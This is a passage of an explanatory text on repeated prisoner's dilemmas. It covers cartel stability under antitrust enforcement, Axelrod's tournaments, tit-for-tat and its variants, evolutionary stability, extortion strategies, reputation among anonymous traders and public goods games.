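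*The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2019) compared perfect, public and private monitoring while keeping the payoffs fixed. Subjects sustained cooperation under all three. When signals were noisy, they used more lenient and more complex strategies, which limited the harm to cooperation. Private signals were therefore less of an obstacle to cooperation than the failure of grim trigger suggests.

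Leniency can make sense when the temptation to defect is small. It was small in the noise-free versions of the first two experiments, which Dal Bó and Fréchette list with g at about a third. Take g = 1/3 with the signals used earlier (δ = 0.9, p = 0.1 and r = 0.9), and compare two rules for public signals:

| Rule | Average time to the first false price war | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
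| Go low for one round after every bad signal | 10 rounds | 0.92 |
| Ignore a single bad signal, but go low for nine rounds after two in a row | 110 rounds | 0.96 |

Both rules deter cheating, and the lenient one wastes less. With g = 1, the lenient rule would fail even if the price war lasted forever, because the first bad signal would carry no penalty and an owner could gain too much by defecting. Forgiving strategies also do well in some evolutionary models, for related reasons.

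### When an outsider is watching

Most countries have made price-fixing illegal since Fink's time, so the members of a cartel now have to worry about investigators as well as each other. Suppose that in every week of high prices a competition authority uncovers the agreement with probability a. Each owner then pays a fine F, and they compete for ever after. Cooperation is worth

V = (1 − aF) / (1 − δ(1 − a))

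If cheating leaves this week's risk of a fine unchanged, the agreement is stable when

δ(1 − a)V ≥ g

Even without a fine, a chance of detection a makes future profits less certain, as if δ had fallen to δ(1 − a). Take δ = 0.9, g = 1 and, for illustration, a 10 percent chance of detection each week. High prices remain profitable on average until the fine reaches 10, or $20,000 for a filling station. But the owners can no longer trust each other once the fine exceeds about 7.7, or $15,300, because expected future profits are then too small to deter cheating. A fine can therefore break up a cartel that would still be worth joining if its members could rely on each other.

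*Leniency programmes* in competition law (unrelated to lenient strategies) reduce or cancel the penalty for a cartel member that reports the others. An owner can then undercut her neighbour and confess in the same week, which gives her 1 + g with no risk of a fine. Cooperation therefore requires V ≥ 1 + g, and in the example the largest fine the cartel can withstand drops to 6.2, or $12,400. If only the first to report escapes the fine, each owner also has to worry that the other will report first, and this strategic uncertainty alone may lead her to confess when she otherwise never would have.

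The same programme can help a cartel by giving its members a new way to punish cheating. An owner who has been cheated can report the cheater, which is a much harsher punishment than a week of low prices.

Enforcement is hard to evaluate because nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden. Levenstein and Suslow warn that prosecutors in effect chose some of the samples in their survey, and cartels that escape notice may be quite different. There is indirect evidence from the United States, which made its leniency programme much more generous in 1993. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found that the authorities discovered more cartels around the time of the change, and that discoveries then fell below their earlier level. If the programme had only made detection easier, discoveries should have stayed high. The later fall suggests that fewer cartels were forming,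 although better concealment could produce a similar decline.

Experimenters can observe every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Bigoni and colleagues let price-setting subjects form illegal agreements. Fines without leniency reduced the number of cartels but raised prices in the remaining ones, because subjects were willing to report a cheat even if they were fined too. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. Prices finally fell when subjects were rewarded for reporting, because they then reported systematically.

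Penalties may also be too low. US sentencing guidelines for price-fixing start from the assumption that cartels raise prices by 10 percent. Economic studies and court verdicts put the average and median increases for past cartels between 15 and 36 percent. If the true figure is 20 percent, a fine based on 10 percent has to be imposed on twice as many offenders to have the intended effect.

Enforcement also makes it harder for cartel members to monitor each other. Fink could publish his rates and hire people to count wagons. A joint sales agency would work even better, but Levenstein and Suslow think a modern authority would detect it too easily. An illegal cartel has to keep fewer records and meet less often, which lowers q and makes false alarms more likely. Public price data make monitoring easier. In Perth, for example, every station can look up what its rivals will charge the next day,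 and pricing software can read such data without anyone meeting.

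## Competing strategies and why none is best everywhere

An owner may face a neighbour who follows any of countless strategies, and would like to know which strategy does well against most of them. In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tried to find out by having computer programs play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other.

### Axelrod's two tournaments

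Axelrod recruited mainly experts in game theory for the first tournament, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), and they sent in 14 programs. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the filling station example, and every game lasted exactly 200 rounds. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. The program with the most points overall won. In a single game, two programs would score 600 each if both always cooperated and 200 each if both always defected.

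Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest program and won with an average of 504 points per game. The runner-up averaged 500, and the random program came last with 276.

Tit-for-tat won by reaching good results for both sides. It did not outscore any single opponent, and it can't, because it never defects more often than the other player. The top eight programs never defected first, so they earned about 600 points from each other. Their order depended mostly on two lower-placed programs, Downing and Graaskamp, which Axelrod called "kingmakers".

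| Program | Score against Downing | Score against Graaskamp | Score against random | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat (1st) | 597 | 597 | 441 | 504 |
| Runner-up (2nd) | 601 | 310 | 573 | 500 |
| Third place | 158 | 433 | 464 | 486 |
| Grim trigger (7th) | 207 | 307 | 598 | 473 |

Of these four strategies, grim trigger scored the most against the random program because it never cooperated again after that program's first defection. For the same reason, it lost hundreds of points against the kingmakers.

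Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, used the original scores to test how much tit-for-tat's win depended on the tournament's format. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.) They split the 15 programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final. Across all 756,756 possible groupings, tit-for-tat won 11 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the original runner-up and 25 percent for the program that had come sixth. When only the top eight programs played each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place.

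They also ranked the programs by how many opponents each had outscored. Tit-for-tat came last, and a program that had originally finished eleventh came first. This is a weaker objection, since the owner of a filling station wants profit and gains nothing from out-earning a neighbour as such. But the regrouping shows that a different draw would probably have produced a different winner.

Axelrod then told everyone how the first tournament had gone and invited entries for a second, which tit-for-tat also won. The 62 entrants in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) knew that each game had a 0.99654 probability of continuing after each move, so they could not plan to defect in the last round. That probability gives a median length of 200 moves, but Axelrod drew five lengths beforehand, averaging 151 moves, and used them for every pair.

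Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs to run on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Results vary because some programs randomize. Tit-for-tat won 63 percent of the repetitions, and Otto Borufsen's program, which originally placed third, won 31 percent. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth place. Its code contained a bug, which Knight and colleagues corrected, but they could not tell whether the bug had affected the 1980 result.

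On average, the programs cooperated 75 percent of the time. Many entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament and designed programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. Their entries helped fill the second tournament with opponents that suited tit-for-tat, so it was not an independent test of the strategy.

### What one mistake does

In both tournaments, every program's moves went through as intended. Suppose instead that two owners have been keeping their prices high, and in week 2 the first owner sets a low price by mistake. The table lists the first owner's price, then the second's. *Win-stay-lose-shift*, in the last column, is one of two repairs explained below.

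| Week | Both play tit-for-tat | Both play win-stay-lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High, high | High, high |
| 2 | Low (mistake), high | Low (mistake), high |
| 3 | High, low | Low, low |
| 4 | Low, high | High, high |
| 5 | High, low | High, high |

Under tit-for-tat, the alternating price cuts continue until one owner makes another mistake. If the owner due to retaliate sets a high price instead, cooperation returns. If the owner due to set a high price sets a low one instead, both stay low until a third mistake. When mistakes are equally likely in either direction, all four combinations of prices become equally common in the long run, however rare the mistakes are. Each owner then averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25 a week instead of 3.

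When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 percent of moves at random, average cooperation in the second tournament fell from 75 to 65 percent, and tit-for-tat no longer won. Borufsen's program, which has a routine for breaking out of alternating defections, finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues note that this comparison is a little unfair, since many entrants would have prepared for mistakes if the rules had included them.

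### Two repairs

*Generous tit-for-tat* always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and it also cooperates with probability q after the other player defects. Sooner or later one owner lets a low price pass, and the feud ends. But if q is too high, the neighbour can profit by alternating between high and low prices or by always going low. The reasoning used for tit-for-tat shows that neither plan pays when

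q ≤ 1 − g / (δ(1 + ℓ)) and q ≤ 1 − g / (δ(1 + g))

For filling stations with weekly prices and a δ of 0.98, the limits are 0.32 and 0.49, so an owner can forgive almost a third of defections. If 1 percent of moves go wrong, two owners who forgive 32 percent of defections still cooperate about 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two tit-for-tat players. But a permanent defector also benefits from this generosity. Against one, a generous owner averages 0.68 a week, while a tit-for-tat player earns almost 1.

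Win-stay-lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs (5 or 3) and switches if it earned 1 or 0. If one owner undercuts by mistake, that owner earns 5 and prices low again, while the other earns 0 and switches to low. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to high. With a 1 percent mistake rate, two owners using this strategy also cooperate about 97 percent of the time.

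Win-stay-lose-shift punishes a deliberate price cut for only one round. This punishment is credible but deters only when δ ≥ g. The filling stations have g = 1 and a δ below 1, so it does not deter undercutting there. An owner who always undercuts would earn 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, averaging 3 with the larger payoff first. Win-stay-lose-shift also does badly against a permanent defector, averaging only 0.5, because it returns to the high price every other week.

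### Evolutionary stability

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everybody uses it, selection removes any rare alternative. Biologists think of strategies spreading through inheritance, but people can also copy whatever seems to pay. Formally, a strategy S is evolutionarily stable if every alternative M meets one of two conditions:

- M earns less against S than S earns against itself.
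- M earns the same against S, but S earns more against M than M earns against itself.

The second condition matters because a rare M mostly meets S and, all else being equal, its occasional meetings with other copies of M decide the outcome. Axelrod and the biologist W. D. Hamilton argued in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that cooperation based on reciprocity can resist invasion once it is fully established.

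Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum disputed this in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1987). A pure strategy never randomizes. Suppose a few players of tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, join a population playing tit-for-tat without mistakes. The two strategies always cooperate with each other, so selection does not remove the newcomers. If a few players of suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first, then join as well, tit-for-tat alternates defections with them forever. With the filling stations' payoffs and δ = 0.9, it earns 23.7 against them. Tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection and earns 27, so it spreads at the expense of tit-for-tat.

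The same argument applies to any pure strategy, including "always defect" and tit-for-tat. When two players use the same pure strategy, some histories never occur. A mutant that behaves differently only after one of those histories therefore does as well as everyone else. A second mutant can then bring about that history and, from then on, reward the first mutant and punish the original strategy. If δ is high enough, this reward outweighs everything else.

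Harmless mutants can also make a population vulnerable to defectors. In a tit-for-tat population where no one makes mistakes, mutants who always cooperate earn the same as everyone else, so their share can rise or fall by chance, which biologists call *neutral drift*. At δ = 0.9, everyone earns 30 per relationship. A permanent defector would earn 50 from an unconditional cooperator and 14 from a tit-for-tat player. If unconditional cooperators come to exceed 44 percent of the population, defectors earn more than 30 on average and begin to spread.

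One response is to use a weaker standard of stability. A strategy is *neutrally stable* if no single mutant can do better than it, even if some do equally well. Tit-for-tat meets this standard at δ = 0.9 when nobody makes mistakes. But the standard considers only one mutant at a time, and the problem above comes from two mutants in succession. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) shows that if δ is high enough, a harmless mutant can drift into any equilibrium population and give a second mutant an advantage.

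Another reply is to allow for mistakes, as Boyd did in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* (1989). If any move can go wrong, every history happens occasionally, so a mutant can no longer differ from the established strategy only in situations that never arise. A strategy with a single best move after every history is then evolutionarily stable, provided mistakes are rare. Win-stay-lose-shift qualifies when δ is above g, but "always defect" qualifies too. Tit-for-tat does not, because unconditional cooperators do better by avoiding the cycles of retaliation that mistakes start between tit-for-tat players.

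Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, studied a population of 100 players who occasionally made mistakes in the *donation game*, a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates gives up c and the other player gains a larger benefit b. When players could respond only to the other's last move and could not randomize, the population cycled. Tit-for-tat replaced defectors, unconditional cooperators replaced tit-for-tat, and defectors returned. The population spent 62 percent of its time at "always defect".

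When players could also take account of their own last move, the result depended on how the cost of cooperating (c) compared with the benefit to the other player (b). When the cost was low, win-stay-lose-shift was the most common strategy, accounting for 26 percent of the time compared with 11 percent for "always defect". When c was more than half of b, "always defect" accounted for 27 percent and win-stay-lose-shift for 8 percent. No strategy lasted permanently, because chance can replace even a stable strategy in a population this small.

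### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson surprised game theorists with *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. They found strategies, called *zero-determinant*, that let one player force a fixed linear relationship between both players' average payoffs. A player can use one kind, an *extortion* strategy, to get a larger share of whatever the two earn above the payoff for mutual defection.

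Suppose an owner wants her average profit above 1 to be three times her neighbour's. Each week she adjusts her probability of going high according to the previous week's prices:

| Last week (she, he) | Her profit above 1 | His profit above 1 | Hers minus three times his | Change in her probability of going high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 2 | 2 | −4 | From 1 to 22/26 |
| High, low | −1 | 4 | −13 | From 1 to 13/26 |
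| Low, high | 4 | −1 | 7 | From 0 to 7/26 |
| Low, low | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stays at 0 |

Each change is exactly 1/26 of the number before it. The share of weeks in which she goes high cannot keep rising or falling forever, so the changes must average zero in the long run. The column before them must then also average zero, so whatever he does, her average profit exceeds 1 by three times as much as his.

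If he always defects, both earn 1. If he always cooperates, he earns 1.91 and she earns 3.73. He earns the most by cooperating fully, but every concession he makes benefits her more than him.

Extortion works only if the opponent adapts and the extortioner does not. When two extortioners meet, each one's payoff above 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both earn 1. An extortioner and a tit-for-tat player also end up with 1 each, since tit-for-tat forces equal payoffs in the long run. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each if they make no mistakes. In a mixed population of the two types, extortioners never earn less than their opponent in any pairing, but they earn less overall than tit-for-tat players and decline.

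Knight and colleagues added several zero-determinant strategies to Axelrod's second tournament. The strategies' rankings varied widely, but a generous one, which accepts a smaller share when cooperation falters, came first.

### Partners and longer memories

A *partner* strategy never defects first and prevents the other player from earning more than mutual cooperation would bring. Cooperating is also the best response to an extortioner, but against a partner it earns the full mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. Tit-for-tat and generous tit-for-tat are partners if δ is high enough and q is within its limits.

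*Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) gives the conditions a partner must meet when strategies use both players' last moves and the game goes on forever without discounting. Suppose b is twice c. After cooperating with a defector, a partner must retaliate with a probability at least as high as its probability of cooperating after mutual defection, and at least half its probability of cooperating after it has defected on a cooperator. Generous tit-for-tat meets both conditions by retaliating at least half the time, and win-stay-lose-shift by always retaliating.

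People often remember more than one round. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, studied strategies that respond to the other player's last n moves. If your opponent looks only at your past moves, you gain nothing by looking at theirs, so your best reply can be a fixed, repeating sequence of moves. Checking whether a strategy with a two-round memory is a partner in the donation game then requires testing it against only two sequences, always defecting and alternating between defecting and cooperating.

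For strategies that count defections, the rule is simple. After k defections in the last n rounds, a partner may cooperate with a probability of at most

1 − (k / n) × (c / b)

With b = 2c and a memory of two rounds, this is 75 percent after one defection and 50 percent after two. Tit-for-two-tats is not a partner because it always forgives a single defection, so a player who defects every other round can exploit it indefinitely.

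Glynatsi and colleagues also simulated evolving populations of players who remembered the previous one to three rounds. Cooperation was high only when partner strategies appeared. A longer memory helped considerably when players could respond to the timing of defections, but much less when they could only count them. The strategies that evolved punished a defection in the most recent round more harshly than an older one.

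A longer memory can benefit a pair without benefiting the individual who has it. *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022) simulated two players who adapted to each other by trying out random strategies. One remembered only the opponent's last move, and the other also remembered its own. With b = 1 and c = 0.2, the player with the shorter memory earned 0.40 and the other earned 0.38. When both players had the longer memory, they earned 0.48 each, compared with 0.38 each when both had the shorter one. Players may therefore gain by using simpler strategies even though both would be better off with more complex ones.

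These models also assume that people know each strategy's average payoff exactly when they decide whom to copy. In *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2024), Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe let players compare only their payoffs from the last round. Average cooperation fell from 52 to 37 percent when b was three times c, and from 98 to 51 percent when b was ten times c.

A defector who has just been forgiven looks more successful than a cooperator, no matter how much worse the defector does on average. Cooperation is then stable only if q is below 1 − 1/(2δ), which is always less than half. If players know the exact averages, q can be as high as 1 − c/(δb), or about 0.9 in a long game when b is ten times c. Players who remembered two or three recent payoffs cooperated almost as much as those who knew the averages.

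### Tournaments with hundreds of strategies

Researchers have since collected published strategies in a software library, so they can test a winner against many more opponents. Knight and colleagues added up to four strategies from the library to Axelrod's second tournament, in every possible combination. Tit-for-tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time, depending on how many they added. But when they entered all 209 at once, the best of the original programs, Borufsen's, came sixteenth. A computer had developed most of the strategies ahead of it by trial and error. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes another tournament, in which tit-for-tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions against a field of 176.

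The computer-trained strategies are not best everywhere either. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran 45,600 tournaments, each with a random selection from 195 strategies. Some tournaments included mistakes, and some had games of uncertain length. No strategy did well in all of them. Computer-trained strategies took most of the top places when games had a fixed length and no mistakes, but most of them had been trained under those conditions and against many of the same opponents. In most types of tournament, the winner tended to cooperate about as often as the average entrant. More forgiving strategies did better when moves could go wrong, but worse when games were short.

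Winning a tournament therefore shows only that a strategy suited those opponents and rules. People in laboratory experiments mostly use "always defect", grim trigger or tit-for-tat, so a program trained against 170 more inventive opponents may well not be the best choice against people.

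## Changing partners and reputation

The two filling stations face each other every week, so the owner who loses from a price cut is also the one who can punish it. But many people deal with partners they may not meet again for a long time. Suppose a random draw pairs up four fuel traders, Anna, Boris, Clara and David, every Monday. The two traders in each pair send each other a load of fuel, and either can defect by watering theirs down. The payoffs are still 5, 3, 1 and 0 (g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5), and nobody can refuse the partner they draw.

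If the traders know each other by name, each can stop cooperating with anyone who has cheated her. But among N traders, a cheat meets any given victim with probability 1/(N − 1) each week, or one week in three when there are four traders. This has the same effect as a low chance of detection, so δ has to be at least g / (g + 1/(N − 1)), which is 0.75 for four traders and 0.99 for a hundred. If the traders are anonymous, private retaliation is impossible because a victim cannot recognise the cheat.

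### Defection that spreads

In 1992 the economist Michihiro Kandori showed that even anonymous traders may be able to keep each other honest. Under his strategy, anyone who has cheated or been cheated defects on every later partner. This is a form of *community enforcement*, in which people other than the victim help to punish a cheat, though in this case they don't know who the cheat is.

Suppose Anna cheats Boris in week 1. In week 2, both will defect on whoever they meet. With probability 1/3 they meet each other and nothing spreads. Otherwise one of them meets Clara and the other meets David, and from week 3 all four defect. It takes 1.5 weeks on average after the first defection for everyone to be affected. If W is what Anna can expect from week 2 onwards, then

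W = (2/3)(1 + g) + (1/3)δW

which gives W = 2(1 + g) / (3 − δ). Honesty pays when

1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g + δW

For these traders, that means δ ≥ 0.69. With six traders, defection usually spreads from two people to four and then to all six, which takes 2.5 weeks on average. Anna has longer to exploit people who haven't heard, so δ must be higher.

| Number of traders | Names known, only the victim retaliates | No names, defection spreads | Names known, everyone shuns a cheat |
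|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Boris could cooperate in week 2 to slow the collapse, so he also needs a reason to pass the defection on. Defecting earns him 0.83 more that week on average, while the delay is worth at most 0.44, so he defects. In a large group, a victim may have much more to lose by starting a collapse. Kandori's result therefore requires a large enough sucker's loss as well as a high δ, as Duffy and Ochs explain in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction* (2008). Glenn Ellison showed in 1994 that a group can limit the damage by using a public random event, such as a lottery draw, to decide when everyone starts cooperating again.

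Without such a restart, one mistake ends cooperation permanently. If each of the four traders accidentally sends a bad load in 1 percent of weeks, the first mistake comes after about 25 weeks on average. A large population probably also includes a few people who defect out of habit or misjudgement. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, show that a small fraction of people committed to fixed behaviour is enough to make this kind of enforcement fail.

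### What anonymous players can achieve in theory

Contagion works in the prisoner's dilemma partly because defecting also protects the person who does it. In other games, punishing can hurt the punisher, and victims may not want to pass the punishment on. But Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2019) proved in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* that sufficiently patient players can still achieve essentially everything they could if all names and moves were public. This is true even when each player sees only the partner's move and there are no records, messages or lottery draws. The theorem covers almost any game and any even number of players from four up.

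In the proof, players communicate through their moves. To send a yes or no, a player makes one move for many rounds and then another for equally many, and the order of the two moves is the message. After a stretch of ordinary play, one player picks a past round at random, and the others report what they did and saw in it. Because players meet in pairs, the number who cooperated with a cooperator is always even. If an odd number of the others report having done so, the remaining player must have done so too. Similar counting identifies the other cases. Nobody knows in advance which round will be picked, so everyone has a reason to behave in all of them.

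Deb and colleagues call their construction "much too complicated" to describe real behaviour. It also requires δ to be extremely close to 1 in a very large population. They conclude that if record-keeping helps patient players, it must do so by allowing simpler or more robust ways to cooperate.

### Strangers in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs tested whether people come to cooperate when their partners change. They had 344 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh play repeated games with δ = 0.9 and g = ℓ = 1, for which contagion is an equilibrium in groups of up to 30. In some sessions, each student kept the same partner throughout a repeated game. In others, the computer re-paired everyone after every round and gave them no information about their new partner. The table shows how often students cooperated in groups of 14.

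| Partners | First round of the first game | First half of the session | Second half | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 48.2% | 46.2% | 63.4% | 54.9% |
| Changing | 42.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |

Students cooperated at similar rates at first, but those with fixed partners learned to cooperate more and those with changing partners learned to cooperate less. Groups of six with changing partners cooperated no more than groups of 14. When a group switched from fixed to changing partners halfway through, cooperation collapsed immediately, and it recovered just as quickly in groups that switched the other way.

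Many of these students were willing to cooperate if others did. In three further sessions, students first stated how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate in a single round for them to cooperate too. Between half and four fifths named a number, typically about eight, and the rest said they would never cooperate. When partners change, a student who wants to reciprocate cannot direct the response at the right person, and cooperation never came close to eight in 13.

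Smaller groups with a weaker temptation can cooperate much more. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, put students at Purdue University in groups of four, with δ = 0.95 and g = ℓ = 1/3. Under these conditions, contagion requires a δ of only 0.44. Anonymous students cooperated 59.5 percent of the time, and the rate rose from 55 percent in the first two repeated games to 67 percent in the last two. In groups of 14 with the same payoffs, students cooperated only 23.6 percent of the time, although they played just one repeated game and so had less chance to learn.

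### Knowing a partner's record

People who rarely meet the same partner twice can still act on what each new partner did to others. In *indirect reciprocity*, people help those who have helped others, and they expect third parties to treat them the same way.

The basic condition is easiest to derive in the donation game, where a cooperator pays c and the partner gains b. Suppose a player knows a partner's record with probability q, and cooperates unless it shows a defection. Someone who always cooperates in this population earns b − c per round. Someone who always defects pays nothing and receives b only from partners who don't know his record, so he earns (1 − q)b. Cooperating pays better when b − c > (1 − q)b, or

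q > c/b

If helping costs a third of what it is worth to the partner, people need to know more than a third of their partners' records. For prisoner's dilemmas in general, with discounting, the same comparison gives

δq ≥ g / (1 + g)

This is the grim-trigger condition with δq in place of δ. Fuel traders with a δ of 0.98 would need to know at least 51 percent of records.

### The problem of just punishment

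This derivation assumes that people will refuse to help a known cheat. Whether they have a reason to refuse depends on how others judge the refusal. Under *image scoring*, a person's record shows only whether they cooperated or defected, while *standing* also takes into account whom they were dealing with, so refusing to help a cheat does not count against them.

Suppose Clara meets Anna, whose record shows that she has cheated. Under image scoring, refusing to help Anna saves Clara c this week but puts a defection on Clara's own record. If that defection makes her next partner refuse her with probability q, she loses qb on average. When q is above c/b, which is also the condition that keeps players honest, she loses more than she saves, so she does better to help Anna than to punish her.

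Standing solves this problem but requires more information. To judge Clara, David has to know that Anna had cheated before Clara refused her. He may also have to know whether Anna had been punishing someone herself, which depends on an even earlier record.

### When a few past actions are enough

Heller and Mohlin worked out when people can sustain cooperation by looking at a small random sample of a partner's past actions. Their model assumes a very large population of extremely patient players who know that a few others are committed to fixed behaviour.

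Defecting gains a player g if the partner cooperates and ℓ if the partner defects. The damage to the player's own record, which we can call L, is the same in both cases because the record does not show what the partner did. To cooperate with cooperators and defect on defectors, a player therefore needs

g ≤ L ≤ ℓ

If g is greater than ℓ, no value of L satisfies this. Players would have more reason to defect on partners with clean records than on likely cheats, so a bad record would bring better treatment. Permanent defection is then the only equilibrium, no matter how many actions players see. This assumes that they respond only to their partner's record. If they can also respond to their own history or the date, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible. In the donation game, g equals ℓ, so it is on the boundary.

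If g is smaller than ℓ, seeing two actions is enough. Everyone cooperates with a partner whose sample shows no defection and defects against one whose sample shows two or more. If the sample shows one defection, they defect with a probability that makes them indifferent. Seeing one action can also be enough, but only if g is at most 1.

For the fuel traders, g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, so records of actions alone cannot keep them honest. Other kinds of record have different limits.

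| What players see about a partner's past meetings | Condition for cooperation | Fuel traders |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's actions (two or more) | g < ℓ | Fails |
| Whether both sides cooperated (two or more meetings) | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 | Fails |
| Both sides' actions (two or more meetings) | g < (1 + ℓ)/2 | Fails |
| The partner's actions towards cooperators only | None | Works |

In the second row, people can see that a meeting went badly but not whose fault it was, so cheating marks both the cheat and the victim. To deter cheating among the fuel traders, a mark must lead a later partner to defect with a probability of at least g / (1 + ℓ), or 2/3. Because each act of cheating marks two traders, it causes more than one further defection on average, so defection spreads through the population.

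Seeing both sides' actions doesn't help here, because when punishment has to be this frequent, a player who defected on a cooperator was more likely punishing an earlier defection than cheating out of habit. The last kind of record works in every prisoner's dilemma, although it contains less information than the one above it. It leaves out how players treated defectors, so players can punish a defector without hurting their own reputation.

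### Records in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs also told one group of students with changing partners the average payoff in their partner's last meeting, and another group their partner's last move. Cooperation stayed below 20 percent in both groups. Compared with no information, the payoff information raised cooperation significantly, but the last move did not. Because g = ℓ, these students gained the same from defecting on a defector as on a cooperator, so Heller and Mohlin's argument gives little reason to expect records of single moves to work.

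In an earlier experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis, players saw part of their partner's history. Camera and Casari report that cooperation in that experiment fell from 25 percent in the first two repeated games to 11 percent in the fifth to seventh. Records can therefore make newcomers more cooperative without sustaining their cooperation.

Fuller records worked much better in Camera and Casari's groups of four. They compared four sets of rules with the same payoffs and δ:

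| Rules | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| Students see only their own partner's move | 59.5% |
| Students see every move in the group, without names | 58.6% |
| Students see only their own partner's move and can fine the partner | 74.2% |
| Students see every move in the group, with identity numbers | 81.5% |

Public information affected cooperation only when it identified people. Even then, students mostly defected on those who had cheated them personally and tended to ignore how a partner had treated others. In a group of four, where any two people meet every third round on average, private retaliation is enough to deter cheating at this δ. The result is good evidence that recognising people helps cooperation, but weaker evidence for indirect reciprocity in a large population.

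Students could spend 5 points to fine their partner 10. A purely self-interested player would never do this, because defecting would bring any later benefit that a fine would. Yet students who had cooperated with a defector fined that partner 58 percent of the time. Those who did cooperated in the next round 76 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those who did not. The students who fined may have been more cooperative to begin with, but fines also let them punish a defector without defecting against their next partner. After subtracting the cost of the fines, groups achieved 65 percent of the possible gains from cooperation, compared with 60 percent without fines and 82 percent with identity numbers.

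These experiments bear on a dispute about medieval trade. Some economists argue that merchants at trade fairs, and the Maghribi traders of the Mediterranean, depended on institutions that identified cheats. Ellison observed that Kandori's theorem casts doubt on this argument, since cooperation is possible in theory even when traders are anonymous. Duffy and Ochs think their results support the argument, because people did not cooperate when partners changed and reputations were not public.

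### New names and false reports

In all these experiments the computer kept the records, so nobody could change their identity or lie about a partner. Outside the laboratory, a cheat may escape a bad record by returning under a new name. If other traders treat newcomers as honest, he can cheat every week and register again before the next one. The threat of a bad reputation then deters him only if a new name costs at least slightly more than the $2,000 he gains by cheating.

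The traders could also make newcomers earn their trust. They could require a newcomer to send good fuel in the first week and accept bad fuel in return, without this counting against the partner's record. This costs the newcomer $3,000, which is enough to deter cheating when δ is at least 2/3. But honest newcomers lose this money too, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

False reports weaken reputation in two ways. False praise hides a cheat's record and so lowers q. False accusations make honesty less rewarding. In the donation game, suppose each player wrongly refuses an honest partner with probability f, and these refusals do not count against anyone. Honest players then earn (1 − f)(b − c), and honesty pays when

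q > f + (1 − f)(c/b)

If c is half of b, a false accusation rate of 20 percent raises the required q from 50 to 60 percent. It also wastes a fifth of the gains from cooperation even if nobody cheats.

People may have good reasons to lie. For instance, someone who expects a reward for punishing cheats can gain by falsely accusing someone. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, studied players who see only their neighbours' moves and pass on reports through a network. Patient players can sustain every outcome that the folk theorem allows, for all payoffs that meet a technical condition, only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. Otherwise, some reports have to go through a single person, who can suppress or invent them. In a network that meets this requirement, news can travel between any two players by two separate routes.

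If Anna, Boris, Clara and David pass reports around a circle, everyone can eventually learn who cheated even if one of them lies. If they pass reports along a line, Boris can keep Anna's cheating from Clara and David. A star, where everyone reports only to Anna, is just as vulnerable because all reports go through her. Benso's proof also assumes that messages are free and that only one player departs from the plan at a time, so it doesn't cover a group of traders who agree to tell the same lie.

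## Shared resources and group size

When Anna sends Boris watered-down fuel, only Boris loses. If a whole group depends on the same good, one person's defection harms everyone a little, and the others may be unable to stop cooperating with the defector without also hurting each other. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow, since each would know that the project depends on him. He thought a thousand people could not, because each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

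### The linear public goods game

Suppose n farmers share the meadow, and each spring every farmer can spend one day clearing the ditches. A day's work produces extra hay worth r days' work, which all n farmers share equally, whether or not they worked. A farmer who works therefore gives up one day and gets back hay worth only r/n days from her own effort. If r is more than 1 but less than n, the group gains from every day of work, yet each farmer does better in any single year by not working. Economists call this a *linear public goods game*.

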